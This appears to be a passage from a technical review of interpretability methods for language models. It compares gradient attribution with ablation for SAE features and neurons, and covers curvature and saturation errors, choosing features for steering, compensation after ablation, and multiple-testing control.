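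When Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 SAE features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. The gradient had closely predicted both changes. Guo and colleagues chose this example using a rule that required attribution to beat FDFI, and only one case qualified. The example therefore illustrates how the two scores can differ but isn't evidence of how often they do.

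Their comparison of whole sets of features provides better evidence. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they used six rules to pick sets of up to ten SAE features, then ablated each set on prompts not used to choose it (for FDFI, they reused the original selection). Ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than ablating those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by regression slope in all 28 combinations. It also had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by difference in means in 24 combinations, and FDFI sets in 23. The advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks, and on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger effect on average.

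Mass-univariate screens such as the rank test and the difference in means are a poor way to find the features whose removal changes the output most. This is partly to be expected, since the attribution rule selects for large ablation effects and the other rules do not. A large change in the probability of a known answer is also not always the aim, since someone who wants to reduce refusals without damaging other answers may prefer a smaller, more specific effect.

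### Where the first-order estimate fails

A gradient describes how the output responds near the current activations, and large edits move beyond that range. Guo and colleagues steered with steps as large as each feature's highest observed activation, and the attribution still had the right sign in at least 93% of cases. With steps five times as large, the attribution was off by more than half its own size in 39% to 74% of cases, depending on the model and how they selected the features.

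Edits to several units can also interact. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the summed attributions predicted that ablating either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely. Both ablations made it less likely, although the predictions for the single features tested on this prompt were close to their actual effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the error for a single edit $\delta$. Its leading part comes from curvature:

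$$F(H+\delta) - F(H) = \nabla F^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top K\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Most of the curvature came from the rest of the network, not from the nonlinear function inside the neuron. The rest of the network's contribution was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone made the estimates worse.

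A second backward pass gives the curvature term for the whole network. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the bottom row of the earlier table, where $x$ is 2, the first-order estimate is −2, the curvature term is +1 and the score is 0.5. Adding the curvature term to the estimate gives −1, the exact effect. A researcher can screen every unit with attribution and correct only those with high scores.

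Saturation is harder to correct. Suppose the model refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $z$ is 10, so a refusal is almost certain. An edit that lowers $z$ by 15 reduces the probability by 0.99. The curve is nearly flat at 10, so the first-order estimate is −0.0007, and adding the curvature term gives only −0.006. The reliability score, about 7.5, correctly flags the problem. Zhang and Wang divide the edit into steps and recompute both terms at each one. Five steps give −1.09 here, much closer to the true change of −0.99. Attribution on the raw score $z$ instead of the probability would avoid this failure, but not saturation elsewhere in the network.

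### Choosing SAE features for steering

Many researchers choose an SAE feature for steering by looking at the texts on which it is active. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often finds the wrong kind of feature. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely.

They identified both kinds by projecting each feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and listing the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the listed tokens. This score needs one run of the model per feature and no labelled data.

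Among 6,800 randomly chosen SAE features from Gemma 2 models, high input scores were common in early layers, high output scores were common in late layers, and few features had both. A layer 8 feature was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary". A layer 22 feature had an input score of zero and a high output score for "hair", and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. A refusal screen may similarly find both features that respond to harmful requests and features that promote the words of a refusal. Both kinds can have a large t-statistic, but the second is likely to be more useful for steering.

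Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores improved steering on AxBench two- to threefold over the benchmark's published SAE results. AxBench rates whether steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In the team's own runs, the filter raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose features failed the filter. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

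Feature splitting is another reason not to steer with only the top-ranked features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering. Features whose directions resembled a probe's direction steered about equally well, so including these neighbours can recover parts of a property that the SAE had split across several features.

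### Two rankings of language neurons in an audit of 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. As part of the audit, they compared activation-based and gradient-based rankings for finding MLP neurons specific to Chinese or English. They set the top-ranked neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out sentences in each language.

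Researchers ranked neurons in 17 models by gradient times activation, which estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When the researchers instead ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much their activations differed between the languages, each effect was significant in seven. A researcher who used only the gradient ranking might conclude that models have special neurons for Chinese but usually not for English, which the other ranking would not support.

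The test set had only 12 sentences per language, so some of the differences in significance may be noise. Both rankings support the weaker conclusion that most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than for another.

The audit found similar problems with other choices. When the team selected neurons that respond to numbers by linear correlation, they found only neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily with the number. In every model, a quadratic fit also found neurons that respond most to a middle value. In a separate experiment, steering seemed to work better in larger models, but the same steering coefficient moved the activations by 12% of their length in one model and 27% in another. After the team scaled the edits to each model's activations and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the trend with model size was no longer significant.

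Of the four findings examined, the only one consistent across all the models was that a linear probe could predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations at its name. This is a claim about what information the activations contain, and testing it doesn't require picking out single units or changing the model.

### When removing a unit changes little

Zeroing a unit can exaggerate its importance by producing unnatural activations. Ablation can also understate a unit's importance because other parts of the network can compensate, so a model may use a unit even if ablating it has no effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, which studied a 7-billion-parameter language model recalling facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt, and measured how much each later layer contributed to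 the logit of the model's top answer, the score used to calculate that answer's probability.

After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these responses together offset about 70% of the drop, so removing a layer that had added 2 to the logit would have lowered it by only about 0.6. The model compensated in this way even though its training had not randomly switched off units, which was an earlier explanation for why models learn to compensate.

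Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensation is usually not a repair. Suppose one unit adds 3 to the output, and another always subtracts two-thirds of whatever the first adds. The output is 1. Removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the output falls by 1 instead of 3, although no backup has switched on. Attribution also gives 1, because the gradient includes the effect through the second unit.

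Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four chat models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The team changed the signal in those neurons by degrees, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through none ($\lambda = 0$) to its value on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost would give a curve with a bend. They found approximately straight lines:

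$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 units and directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero at a false discovery rate of 0.05. The slope was negative for 52 of them, so they worked against the signal even in the intact model. The team had chosen the 81 because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so working against the signal may be less common among other units.

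Other recent work also suggests that backups exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in GPT-2 small. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads for a task that relies mainly on three other heads. Scores from removing one head at a time hardly distinguished the eight from the rest, with an AUC of 0.60. Scores based on how much each head's importance grew after removing the three main heads did much better, with an AUC of 0.94.

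*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both patterns in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, the backup heads responded more strongly, while other heads gradually stopped suppressing the answer. Removing only the direct input from the retrieval heads did not reproduce the backup response, so a simple offsetting effect on that path cannot explain it.

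Gradients can miss true redundancy too. Consider a model whose output is 1 whenever at least one of two units is active. When both are active, removing either one alone changes nothing, and both gradients are zero. Only removing both reveals that the model depends on them. Testing every pair is possible for a short list, but 1,000 candidates make 499,500 pairs. Researchers can reduce the number of tests by ablating groups of units that a screen found to be correlated with each other, since units that carry the same information may back each other up.

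### Error control for causal scores

Measuring effects instead of correlations does not remove the multiple-testing problem. An ablation gives the exact effect of that edit on a given prompt, but the researcher usually wants the average effect on other prompts. Suppose the attributions of 65,536 SAE features vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1 between prompts, and no feature has any effect on average. With 100 prompts, the largest average attribution will still be about 0.044. A feature with a true average of 0.02 would probably not stand out, and would need about 600 prompts to have an even chance of passing a Bonferroni correction.

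The remedies are the same as for a screen. Each prompt gives one attribution per unit, so a researcher can use a t-test to check whether a unit's average attribution differs from zero, correct for the number of units and set a minimum effect size. The t-test is again unreliable for SAE features that are rarely active.

A fair estimate of the selected units' effects requires new prompts. Wu and colleagues picked the neurons that best distinguished a concept, and these separated it by about 6 standard deviations on the examples used for selection but about 2 on others. On those other examples, some of the neurons did worse than neurons selected for made-up concepts. Forcing the most selective neurons to high values garbled the text without producing the concept, whereas using a direction across many units did produce it.

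A researcher can combine the methods by computing attributions for all 65,536 features on 500 prompts, choosing the 50 features with the largest attributions, and ablating only those features on 500 new prompts. The ablations then take 25,000 runs of the model instead of about 33 million.
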